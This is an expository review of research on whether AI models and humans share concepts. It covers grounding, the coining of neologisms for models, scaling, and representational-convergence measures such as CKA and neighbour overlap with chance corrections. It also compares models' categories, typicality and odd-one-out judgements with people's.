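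The navigation assistant leaves out the acceptance phase. It displays a route, and the eighty-year-old woman can't find out how it interpreted "safe" until she reaches the broken flagstones. If it had first asked whether she wanted to avoid streets with recorded crime, she could have told it about the paving. Even then, the assistant would need data about paving to correct the misunderstanding.

Grounding also has limits as a test of shared concepts. Understanding that is good enough for the current purpose may fail on a case that neither side has considered. A fitting reply is also weaker evidence of understanding from a language model than from a person, because developers train models to produce fitting replies. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who teaches his five-year-old son a game and keeps checking the boy's understanding long after the boy thinks he has understood. People who give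 an AI system important instructions have reason to keep checking too.

### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues treat understanding an AI system as a problem of communication. Chess grandmasters developed words such as "fork" and "pin" by playing and discussing games together, and without these words their discussions would be long-winded. Hewitt and colleagues propose that people and machines develop *neologisms* in the same way. Researchers add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent that word. The word can communicate a human concept to the machine or a machine concept to people, and users can combine it with ordinary words, much as English speakers made "houseboat" from "house" and "boat".

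The first reason for using a new word is to avoid reading human meanings into a machine. Researchers like to find human-like things in neural networks, and a familiar label such as "sentiment neuron" makes it easy to stop looking for differences. Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's version its own name, and would likewise distinguish what a model rates as a good answer from what people mean by "good". This is sensible, but a new name can also mislead, because it encourages people to assume that the concept is foreign. If a machine's "good" matched ours, the separate name would obscure that. Whichever name they use, researchers have to compare the two concepts on actual cases.

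A word must also have a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact position of every chair around one table would be too specific to use again, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues see a similar choice in AI research. A full account of a network's calculations is too detailed for anyone to grasp, but a record of its inputs and outputs reveals too little about what it will do next.

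Some researchers would prefer an exhaustive map of a model's inner parts, with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues reply that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a worm, *C. elegans*, and still don't adequately understand it. They add that nobody would study machine intelligence atom by atom, so everyone accepts some abstraction. Both points count against relying on a map alone, but they don't show that words provide the right level of abstraction. A partial map could also help researchers check whether a new word names anything real inside the model.

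Finally, the learner has to know enough already to grasp the concept. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help from a teacher or a more capable peer. A new word lets people refer to a concept, but they can learn the concept only if it lies within this zone. That is why the researchers who extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero tried to teach them to world champions rather than beginners.

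In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest that the model itself could be the teacher. Over a long conversation, it would work out what a person already knows and use that to choose what to teach next, which resembles grounding. They admit that this depends on a cooperative model, and think that inspecting a model's workings directly is better suited to high-stakes cases where the model might deceive.

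Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, which they illustrate with AlphaGo's move 37 but do not try to prove. A later summary of their work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, attributes the difference to models deriving their concepts from trillions of pieces of text, varied training signals and quirks of design. But concepts with such complicated origins may still resemble ours, and Wentworth could reply that so much data about one world should push a model towards the same abstractions. The proposal would still work with a weaker premise, since new words would be useful even if only some important concepts differed.

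### Will scale close the gap?

Hewitt and colleagues reject the view that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as developers train larger models on more data. Defenders of that view can point out that models once could barely write a coherent paragraph and now write poetry and computer code. If that trend continued, humans and machines would eventually share all their concepts.

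Hewitt and colleagues make two replies. The first is that a change people would consider meaningless, such as one odd word in a prompt, can drastically alter a model's answer, and nobody can explain why. They expect such cases to persist. These cases show that models differed from people at the time of writing, but they are weak evidence that the difference will last. Rane and colleagues cite work on image classifiers which found that training them to resist similar changes also made their decisions easier to interpret, so this part of the gap may be fixable.

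Their second reply is that superhuman systems will widen the gap, because by definition people don't yet know how to do what such systems can do. But greater ability doesn't always require new concepts. A calculator outperforms everyone at multiplication without any new concept of number, and a chess program can win partly by examining more positions. Still, some superhuman skill probably depends on unfamiliar concepts, as the work on AlphaZero suggests.

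The two sides are partly talking about different gaps, since larger models might acquire nearly all human concepts while also forming more and more of their own. Most available measurements concern the first process. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 people and five language models rate 766 words from spoken stories on ten qualities. They then tested how well the ratings explained the way listeners' brain activity followed the storyteller's. Larger models came closer to people on both measures. The largest remaining differences concerned emotion, social life and whether something is animate. The newest model they used was GPT-4.1, so current models may do better.

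Results from work with images are also mixed. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that stronger models that handle both pictures and text start out closer to people's judgements of similarity. But in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), the match between vision models and recordings of brain activity rose with more data and computing power and then levelled off. Increasing model size helped less than adding data. Results also depend on the measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), some measures of similarity between language and vision models no longer rose with scale after calibration.

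Scale has therefore brought models closer to many human concepts, as its defenders say, but these studies don't show that it will close the rest of the gap. None of the studies counts the concepts that machines have and people lack, so we can't tell from them whether that number is growing.

### Could existing words do the work?

Another view is that people already have all the words they need. English speakers often extend their knowledge by combining existing words into longer descriptions, without inventing new ones. If so, researchers only need a method for turning machine concepts into ordinary language.

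Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. They ask the reader to imagine having to describe a house each time instead of using the word "house". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in their title, that we can't understand AI with our existing vocabulary. New words also make communication harder until both sides have learned them. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding that replacing one word in a text with a newly coined near-synonym cut the performance of machine translation almost in half.

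In follow-up experiments, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues found that a long description worked nearly as well as a new word (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025). On average, the description moved a model 83 per cent of the way to the desired behaviour, compared with 92 per cent for the new word. These were simple concepts such as "short answer" and "flattery", for which English already has words, so the experiments don't show how well a description would work for a concept unfamiliar to humans. An existing word can also affect a model in a way that no human reader would guess. The model offered "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant a single-sentence answer, and asking it for a "lack answer" did make its replies much shorter.

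*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a more ambitious test of ordinary English. The researchers trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first copy receives one of the model's internal states, which is a list of numbers, and describes it in English. The second receives only the description and reconstructs the numbers from it. Training rewards a close match. The pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is the score for always guessing the average state.

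Ordinary English can thus carry a good deal of the information in a model's internal states. The missing information might be concepts that English has no words for, or just details that a short description left out, and the score doesn't distinguish between these. The descriptions also contained false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced the number of false claims, but found that prolonged training could make the method worse at some of the auditing tasks they wanted it for.

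Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The second copy needs only enough information to identify the state, and a sentence can provide that while being wrong about what the state does. Similarly, a librarian may be able to find a book from the description "the red one by the window", though it gives no information about the book's contents.

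Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence beyond reconstruction. When a model was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description of its internal state to be about a mouse, turned the edit back into numbers and added them to the state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This links the description to what the model does next, at least for a plan as simple as a rhyme, which people already have words for.

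## Do separately trained models come to represent the world alike?

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world determines which concepts a capable mind forms. If that is right, models that different teams train on different data should organise their inputs in increasingly similar ways as they improve. Researchers can test this by comparing models with one another, without first settling how to measure human concepts. If capable models organised their inputs very differently from one another, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

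### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks with different data and training objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Huh and colleagues compare pictures and sentences to these shadows, and suggest that larger networks recover more of the world behind them.

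Part of their evidence comes from 78 vision models that differ in design, training data and objective. Models that could solve many image tasks represented photographs in much the same way, while weaker models varied more. The researchers also showed vision models pictures from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and checked whether pictures that a vision model represented similarly had captions that a language model represented similarly. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models.

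Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. For an idealised world, they also prove convergence. Some training methods push the similarity of two observations, a and b, towards

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. The value is high for things that occur together more often than chance would predict. If a camera and a writer each recorded every event with its own distinct picture or phrase, these probabilities would be the same in both records. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same similarities.

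Real pictures and text can each leave out information that the other conveys. Huh and colleagues concede that language may not capture the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to see how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech. In line with this, they found that vision and language models had more similar representations when captions described the pictures in more detail.

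### Two ways to score similarity

Real representations are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but one number per item is enough to show how the scores work. Suppose models A and B each place five items on a line, with zero at the average position:

| Item | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest neighbour in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finch | −4 | 7 | Sparrow |
| Sparrow | −3 | 6 | Finch |
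| Trout | −1 | −6 | Salmon |
| Salmon | 0 | −5 | Trout |
| Hammer | 8 | −2 | Salmon |

*Neighbour overlap* is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, averaged over all items. With k = 1, each of the five items has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 1. If the hammer's nearest neighbour in B had been the sparrow, the overlap would be 4/5, or 0.8.

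*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses every pair of items. In this example, the similarity of two items is the product of their positions. The finch and the trout have a similarity of 4 in A, where they lie on the same side of the average, and −42 in B, where they lie at opposite ends. Writing Kᵢⱼ for the similarities in A and Lᵢⱼ for those in B,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs, including each item with itself. The score is 1 when the two tables of similarities are proportional. Here it is 3,136 / 13,500, or about 0.23. The models agree perfectly about which items are neighbours but poorly about the overall layout.

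Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap, partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They also doubted that it matters exactly how similar a model's representations of unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. When they compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours, the overlap between language and vision models was higher for more capable models but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

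### Why larger models can score higher by chance

Two unrelated models will share some neighbours by chance. Each of n items has n − 1 possible neighbours, so a neighbour in A has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being one of the k neighbours in B, and this is the expected overlap. In the five-item example, it is 1/4. For ten neighbours among 1,024 captioned pictures, as in the Wikipedia test, it is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01. A score of 0.16 is low in absolute terms but about sixteen times the overlap expected by chance.

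This baseline is the same for small and large models, but the baseline for CKA rises with a model's *width*, the length of the lists of numbers it uses, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Very long random lists are almost unrelated to one another, so in each of two unrelated wide models, every item may look similar only to itself. Their tables of similarities then match even though the models have nothing in common.

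*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the average CKA of randomly paired items. If the items vary along effectively p directions in one model and q in the other, the average is √(p × q)/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. With 1,024 items, this is about 0.05 if p and q are both 50, and about 0.49 if they are both 500. In the five-item example, the items vary along only one direction in each model, so the average is 0.25, and the models' score of 0.23 is no better than chance.

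*Depth* inflates scores too. A network processes its input in a series of layers, and nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 24 layers each allow 576 comparisons, and two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by chance. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores could rise without any convergence.

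Gröger and colleagues correct for this with a shuffling test. They leave one model's items in order and shuffle the other's, so that the picture of a trout might go with the caption about a hammer. This destroys any real correspondence but leaves width and depth unchanged. They then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the highest-scoring layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold, t, that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. An original score s becomes

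(s − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if s is below t. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are near which, but not on the distances between them or the overall layout. They named this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle.

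*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) shows how misleading uncorrected scores can be. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.61 between trained language models and 0.86 between models with random internal numbers, which had learned nothing. They attribute much of the apparent convergence to shared architecture, but the effect of width probably contributes too, because they used only 800 problems.

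### What happens with millions of pictures

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that comparing models on about a thousand pictures can reveal only coarse agreement. If a small collection contains just two pictures of cars, a vision model and a language model will probably both match them with each other because there is nothing closer. In a large collection, the vision model may match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car.

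Koepke and colleagues tested this with one vision model and one language model. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pictures to 0.008 among 15 million. That is still about 12,000 times the chance level, but identical representations would score 1 with any number of pictures. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so a larger collection does not always lower the score this much.

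When the researchers kept k at 1 per cent of the collection as it grew, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. By this standard, the "local" agreement that survived the shuffling test, and that the Aristotelian hypothesis relies on, is also coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent of the collection.

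The visual detail missing from captions explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues gave language models descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. Agreement with the vision model stopped improving once the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all pairs of photographs by distance, agreement reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the level found between vision models.

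They also used 55 language models to check whether the trend Huh and colleagues found had continued. Among recent models, better scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer came with correspondingly closer agreement with vision models. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common sense. However, they kept the vision models fixed, so better vision models might allow closer agreement.

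### Shared relations and shared distances

Neighbour overlap compares only nearby items and ignores exact distances, while CKA compares all items and depends on exactly how similar they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. Each model's items are linked into a *minimum spanning tree*, the network with the shortest total length that connects them all. The measure is the number of links that two models' trees share.

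In the five-item example, both trees link the finch to the sparrow, the trout to the salmon, and the salmon to the hammer. The fourth link joins the birds to the other items, through the trout in A and the hammer in B. The trees share three of their four links, so their score is 0.75.

After the shuffling correction, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. You et al. then weighted each shared neighbour or link by how closely its length matched. When a 1 per cent mismatch cut the credit by almost two thirds, the scores for both neighbours and trees fell to under 6 per cent of their original values. The increase with model size also flattened, which is more telling than the drop because stricter matching lowers any score. You et al. conclude that models converge on relations across the whole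 collection, and much less on distances.

Shi and colleagues doubt that the trees reveal much beyond shared nearest neighbours. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so two models that share nearest neighbours must share many links. In the five-item example, all three shared links join nearest neighbours, and the only link that describes the wider layout differs. In real pairs of vision and language models, about 88 per cent of the shared links joined nearest neighbours. The links that did not join nearest neighbours matched more often than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched more in larger models.

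In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest why models might agree on which objects are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They propose that models largely agree about which attributes an object has but weight those attributes differently. Two objects that share many attributes would then be neighbours in every good model, though the distance between them would vary. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones, which they attribute to noise from scarce data. If so, measuring agreement on common words may overstate how much models agree on rare ones.

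### How a correction can remove a trend

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies seem to conflict because they apply criteria of different strength. If two models agree on all distances, they must agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every item's neighbours. Neither inference works in reverse, as the five-item example shows. Huh and colleagues claimed something close to the strongest kind of agreement, but their evidence was for a much weaker kind. Koepke and colleagues made the test stricter by adding pictures while keeping k fixed. This compares the models over shorter distances, so at least part of the collapse they found comes from that change of scale.

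The argument also affects the shuffling test. Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.40 with a vision model and a chance threshold of 0.20. Its corrected score is (0.40 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.25. A larger model has a higher CKA of 0.50, but its threshold is 0.40, so its corrected score is lower, at (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or about 0.17.

This can happen because the threshold depends on the highest score among all the layers after shuffling. That score tends to come from the layers whose items vary along the most directions, which need not be the layers where the models really match. If the number of directions in those layers grows faster than the real match improves, the correction removes the trend. Neighbour overlap has the same chance baseline in every layer, so its trend remains. The contrast behind the Aristotelian hypothesis could therefore come partly from the correction.

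Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. They measured each trend as a rank correlation between model size and CKA, where 1 means that the score always rises with size and −1 that it always falls:

| Family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

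When they compared layers chosen in advance, either halfway through each model or at the end, the correction did not reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that convergence of the overall layout remains an open question.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the original hypothesis is right. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. Correcting each pair of layers before choosing the highest score also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. Rescaling the numbers beforehand with a different standard method reversed the BLOOMZ trends at the halfway layer for both CKA and neighbour overlap. The most secure finding is that capable vision and language models share far more neighbours than expected by chance, at least at a coarse scale.

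### Common data or a common world?

Two AI systems could share a concept that no human has, so agreement between models does not show that they agree with people. Landau and Keren point out that these similarity scores also cannot settle what a model's internal states represent, because they only compare how two models relate the same inputs to one another. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the view that representations align but argues that there is no good reason to also appeal to an underlying Platonic reality.

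Models can also represent a question similarly and then handle it differently. Usama and Chang divided each language model's layers at the point where its internal state began to indicate whether its answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Some distinctions that matter in instructions may be especially fragile. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested how different changes to sentences affect agreement between language models, and changes of logical scope reduced it most. For example, "not every door is locked" and "every door is unlocked" differ in logical scope.

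The models may also agree because they learned from the same material. Koepke and colleagues say that agreement on broad categories is to be expected when models train on overlapping internet data. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, found that models were more similar when their training data or their tasks overlapped, and most similar when both did. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that today's large models cannot be trained on completely independent data, and that separating the effect of shared data from that of the world's shared structure remains an open problem.

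Training models on the same data does not guarantee that they will represent it alike. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), small networks with different training histories all learned to recognise handwritten digits with about 98.7 per cent accuracy, but their representations remained measurably different. This result might not hold for much larger networks.

The best evidence so far that sharing a world makes models' representations more alike comes from Google DeepMind. *Unique Lives, Shared World* (Han, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) trained 20 vision models from scratch, each on video from a single person's viewpoint. Some of the people were cooking in their own kitchens, some were walking through cities, and others recorded a week of daily life. When shown two views of an unfamiliar scene, the models matched patches of one view to patches of the other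 in very similar ways, although their training videos did not overlap.

This supports the convergence view for the geometry of space. But all 20 models had the same architecture and were trained on the same task, filling in missing parts of one view from another. These similarities may account for some of the agreement. Agreement about how surfaces line up also doesn't show that models would agree about which streets are safe.

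A more decisive experiment would use artificial worlds whose rules the researchers had written themselves. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) already uses a set-up that distinguishes an underlying world from the way researchers sample data from it. Researchers could train models of different designs, on different tasks, and compare three groups on the same new items, with corrections for chance:

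| What the models learn from | Agreement if the world drives it | Agreement if the data drive it |
|---|---|---|
| The same recordings of one world | High | High |
| Separate recordings of one world, made with different sensors | High | Low |
| Recordings of two worlds with the same objects but different rules | Low | Low |

The middle row distinguishes between the explanations. If the world causes models to agree, then as the amount of data grows, agreement between models trained on separate recordings should also approach agreement between models trained on the same recordings.

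An artificial world can show that this kind of convergence is possible, but not how strongly the real world favours particular concepts. To test that, researchers would need large, separate datasets that people had not organised by their own concepts. Written text is unsuitable because people write about what they have words for. Even Han and colleagues' videos record what a person chose to look at, so a stricter test would use cameras and other sensors that nobody had aimed.

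## How closely do machine concepts match human ones?

Researchers also give models and people the same items and compare which ones the two groups put in a category, treat as its best examples, and treat as most alike.

### Categories and their best examples

Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Psychologists call this *typicality*. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and others asked people to rate how well hundreds of items fitted categories such as furniture and fruit. People rated an orange as a typical fruit and a squash as an atypical one. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) combined three of these studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared the results with more than 40 open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect.

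The researchers compared the models' concepts with human ones by analyzing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to encode each item, rather than by asking the models questions. They used the k-means algorithm to sort the embeddings into as many groups as people had categories. They then scored the match between the groups and the human categories from 0, for the overlap expected by chance, to 1, for identical groups. Embeddings from the point where a word enters the network, before any context affects them, averaged about 0.45. Those from each model's best layer scored about 0.55. Larger models had no clear advantage. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

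The models did much worse on typicality. The researchers checked, for example, whether the embedding of "robin" was closer to that of "bird" than the embedding of "penguin" was. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as people's and 0 means no relation, most models scored below 0.2, and BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best were even worse at ranking their members.

Shani and colleagues attribute the difference to a trade-off between *compression* and *meaning*. The word "bird" compresses knowledge about thousands of species, but a group that is too broad loses the differences between its members. They score any way of grouping items as

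L = complexity + β × distortion

*Complexity* is the number of bits you learn about an item's identity from knowing its group. If eight items form two groups of four, knowing the group halves the possibilities, so the complexity is 1 bit. It would be 3 bits if every item had its own group, and 0 if all eight shared one. *Distortion* is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group, so it is high when a group contains very different things. The weight β, here 1, sets how much distortion counts. A low score means the grouping is simple and the members of each group are close together.

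The groups that k-means made from the models' embeddings always scored lower, which is better, than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them reason flexibly. But k-means chooses groups whose members are close to the centre, which lowers the distortion term in the score. People did not form categories like "furniture" to be compact in a model's embeddings, so human categories would probably have scored worse even if models stored as much detail as people do. The typicality result is better evidence of a real difference.

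Even that result may understate what models know. Shani and colleagues had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because outsiders can't obtain their embeddings. The distance between two embeddings may also differ from the answer a model would give if asked. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings were comparable to those of human participants.

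In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared people's similarity judgements with both the answers and the internal states of AI models. For Qwen2-VL, a small model that handles images, the answers correlated with people's at 0.70, but the distances between internal states correlated at only 0.42. Those states came only from the part of the model that processes images, which may explain some of the gap. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the figures were close, at 0.51 and 0.49. Xu and colleagues recorded LLaMA3-70B's internal states while the model was working out a concept from its description, and found that those states also predicted people's judgements well.

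Asking a model doesn't always produce human-like answers, however. Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and glasses, and gave eight open models the same task. For each thing, they compared the five examples people gave most readily with the five each model gave most readily. Only 24 per cent of the best model's examples matched people's. Dogs were among its better matches. Its list included the German shepherd, golden retriever and labrador, as people's did, but its other two were the beagle and husky rather than the dachshund and chihuahua. Models also invented examples, such as a geranium with rosemary leaves.

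Some of the mismatch reflects the models' greater knowledge. For example, one model listed 26 real kinds of orchid, while people came up with 5. When given a list of people's examples, the models picked the right category from all 187 between 84 and 98 per cent of the time, though some examples contained the category's name, which made the task easier. In both studies, models largely matched people on what belongs in a category, but much less on which members come to mind first or seem most typical. Neither study included the strongest models of its time.

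### Which is the odd one out?

One person's 3 on a rating scale may be another's 4. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out that asking people to pick the odd one out of three things avoids this problem, and many researchers use this task. The third item also provides a context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third item is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine. Researchers have collected 4.7 million such answers from 12,340 people, using pictures of 1,854 objects from a database called THINGS.

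*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) used the odd-one-out task to find where vision models differ from people. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), by two of the same researchers, gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish because it is the animal least like the other two. Most vision models pick the cat, apparently because of background colour and texture.

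Muttenthaler and colleagues then collected new answers from 473 people on three kinds of question. Some compared very different things, some compared things within one category, and some tested whether a picture fell inside or outside a category. The table gives the percentage of questions on which models chose the same picture as most people. Guessing would score about 33 per cent. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

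| Type of question | Original models | Retrained models | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Things within one category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Inside or outside a category | 70–94 | Up to 93 | 89 |

Like the language models in Shani and colleagues' study, the original models were good at category boundaries but poor at relating one broad category to another. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit because the pictures had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both language and images, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models. Both Gemini models are now well behind the leading models.

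The researchers wanted to retrain the vision models on human judgements, but the THINGS answers cover so few images that a powerful model would memorise them and lose many of its other skills. They therefore added a small adapter to one vision model and trained only the adapter. The adapted model predicted people's answers 61.7 per cent of the time. Disagreement among people limits any predictor to about 66.7 per cent. The researchers used the adapted model as a "teacher" to answer millions of new odd-one-out questions about a million other images. They then trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's answers and its confidence in each one.

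The retrained models represented animals as more similar to other animals and less similar to plants and furniture. They were also less certain about questions that took people longer to answer. For questions about very different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from below 0.2 to about 0.5. In 32 of 40 tests, the models also became better at recognising a category from a single labelled picture.

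These results offer evidence for both sides of the debate about convergence. Ordinary training did not lead the models to organise pictures by broad categories as people do, which counts against the claim that capable systems acquire human categories by default. But adopting those categories also improved the models' performance on tasks other than imitating people, as one would expect if human categories reflect real structure in the world. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because those tasks also used labels that people had chosen, such as types of bird and kinds of scene. A model with human-like categories would have an advantage whether or not those categories were the natural ones.

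### Colour, touch and sight

Odd-one-out answers can also show *why* a system finds two things alike. Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million answers from each of two models. GPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw pictures of them. For each model, the researchers used a statistical method to find 66 dimensions that together predicted its answers. These included how closely an object is connected with animals, food or transport. The researchers compared the models' dimensions with 66 that others had derived from people's answers in the same way.

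People and both models shared 38 dimensions, though Du and colleagues counted a correlation of only 0.2 as a match. With a threshold of 0.4, 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's matched human ones. People's choices depended on colours such as red and black, for which neither model had a clear dimension. The models had separate dimensions for vegetables and livestock, while people relied on broader ones. This implies that the distinction between livestock and wild animals mattered less to people's choices, but not necessarily that they can't make it.

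Word ratings show a similar gap. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. As the title indicates, the models lacked the part of a concept that involves the senses and movement. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did. The researchers linked its gains to training on images, which also seemed to help with related qualities such as touch.

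If so, the gap should shrink as more models learn from pictures. But *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on images matched people's judgements of similarity no better than text-only models did, and matched them less well once the researchers accounted for other differences between the models. The study included few models trained on images, though, and tested them on the names of objects, without pictures.

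### Questions that people find easy

GPT-3.5 and the first Gemini are several generations old. The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 of them on questions that people find easy. In one question, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in 136 sets of four, and the questions within a set differ only in details such as names or layout.

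The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. People working without tools answered only the original question in each set, and were right 91 per cent of the time. Neither figure reflects ordinary performance, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and at least three of four people had got right.

Kelly and colleagues also used a much stricter measure, on which a model passes a set only if it answers each of the four questions correctly four times. The five best models averaged 86 per cent, so even excellent models sometimes get simple questions wrong. This doesn't show that they are less reliable than people, because nobody tested people with the same sixteen attempts. If people's mistakes were independent, someone who was right 91 per cent of the time would answer all four questions in a set correctly about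 68 per cent of the time, even with a single try at each.

People and models differ most clearly in which questions are hard for them. People did worst on questions of logic and arithmetic and best on questions about pictures, while models did the opposite. Across 19 narrower question types, people's and models' accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest type for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects was among the easiest for people and the hardest for models. The people had answered a larger pool of candidate questions than the models, so we can compare the order of difficulty but not the scores. Still, a user who relies on their own experience of what is hard to decide which of a model's answers need checking may well check the wrong ones.

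Most of the models' mistakes look like visual errors rather than differences in concepts. An AI judge that sorted the wrong answers by cause attributed 73 per cent to visual errors, and a second AI judge gave almost the same figure. A model that counts four keys on a ring of five presumably knows what a key is. When one of the twelve best models made a mistake in a set of four questions, it had usually answered the other three correctly on every try, which would be odd if it lacked a concept that all four required.

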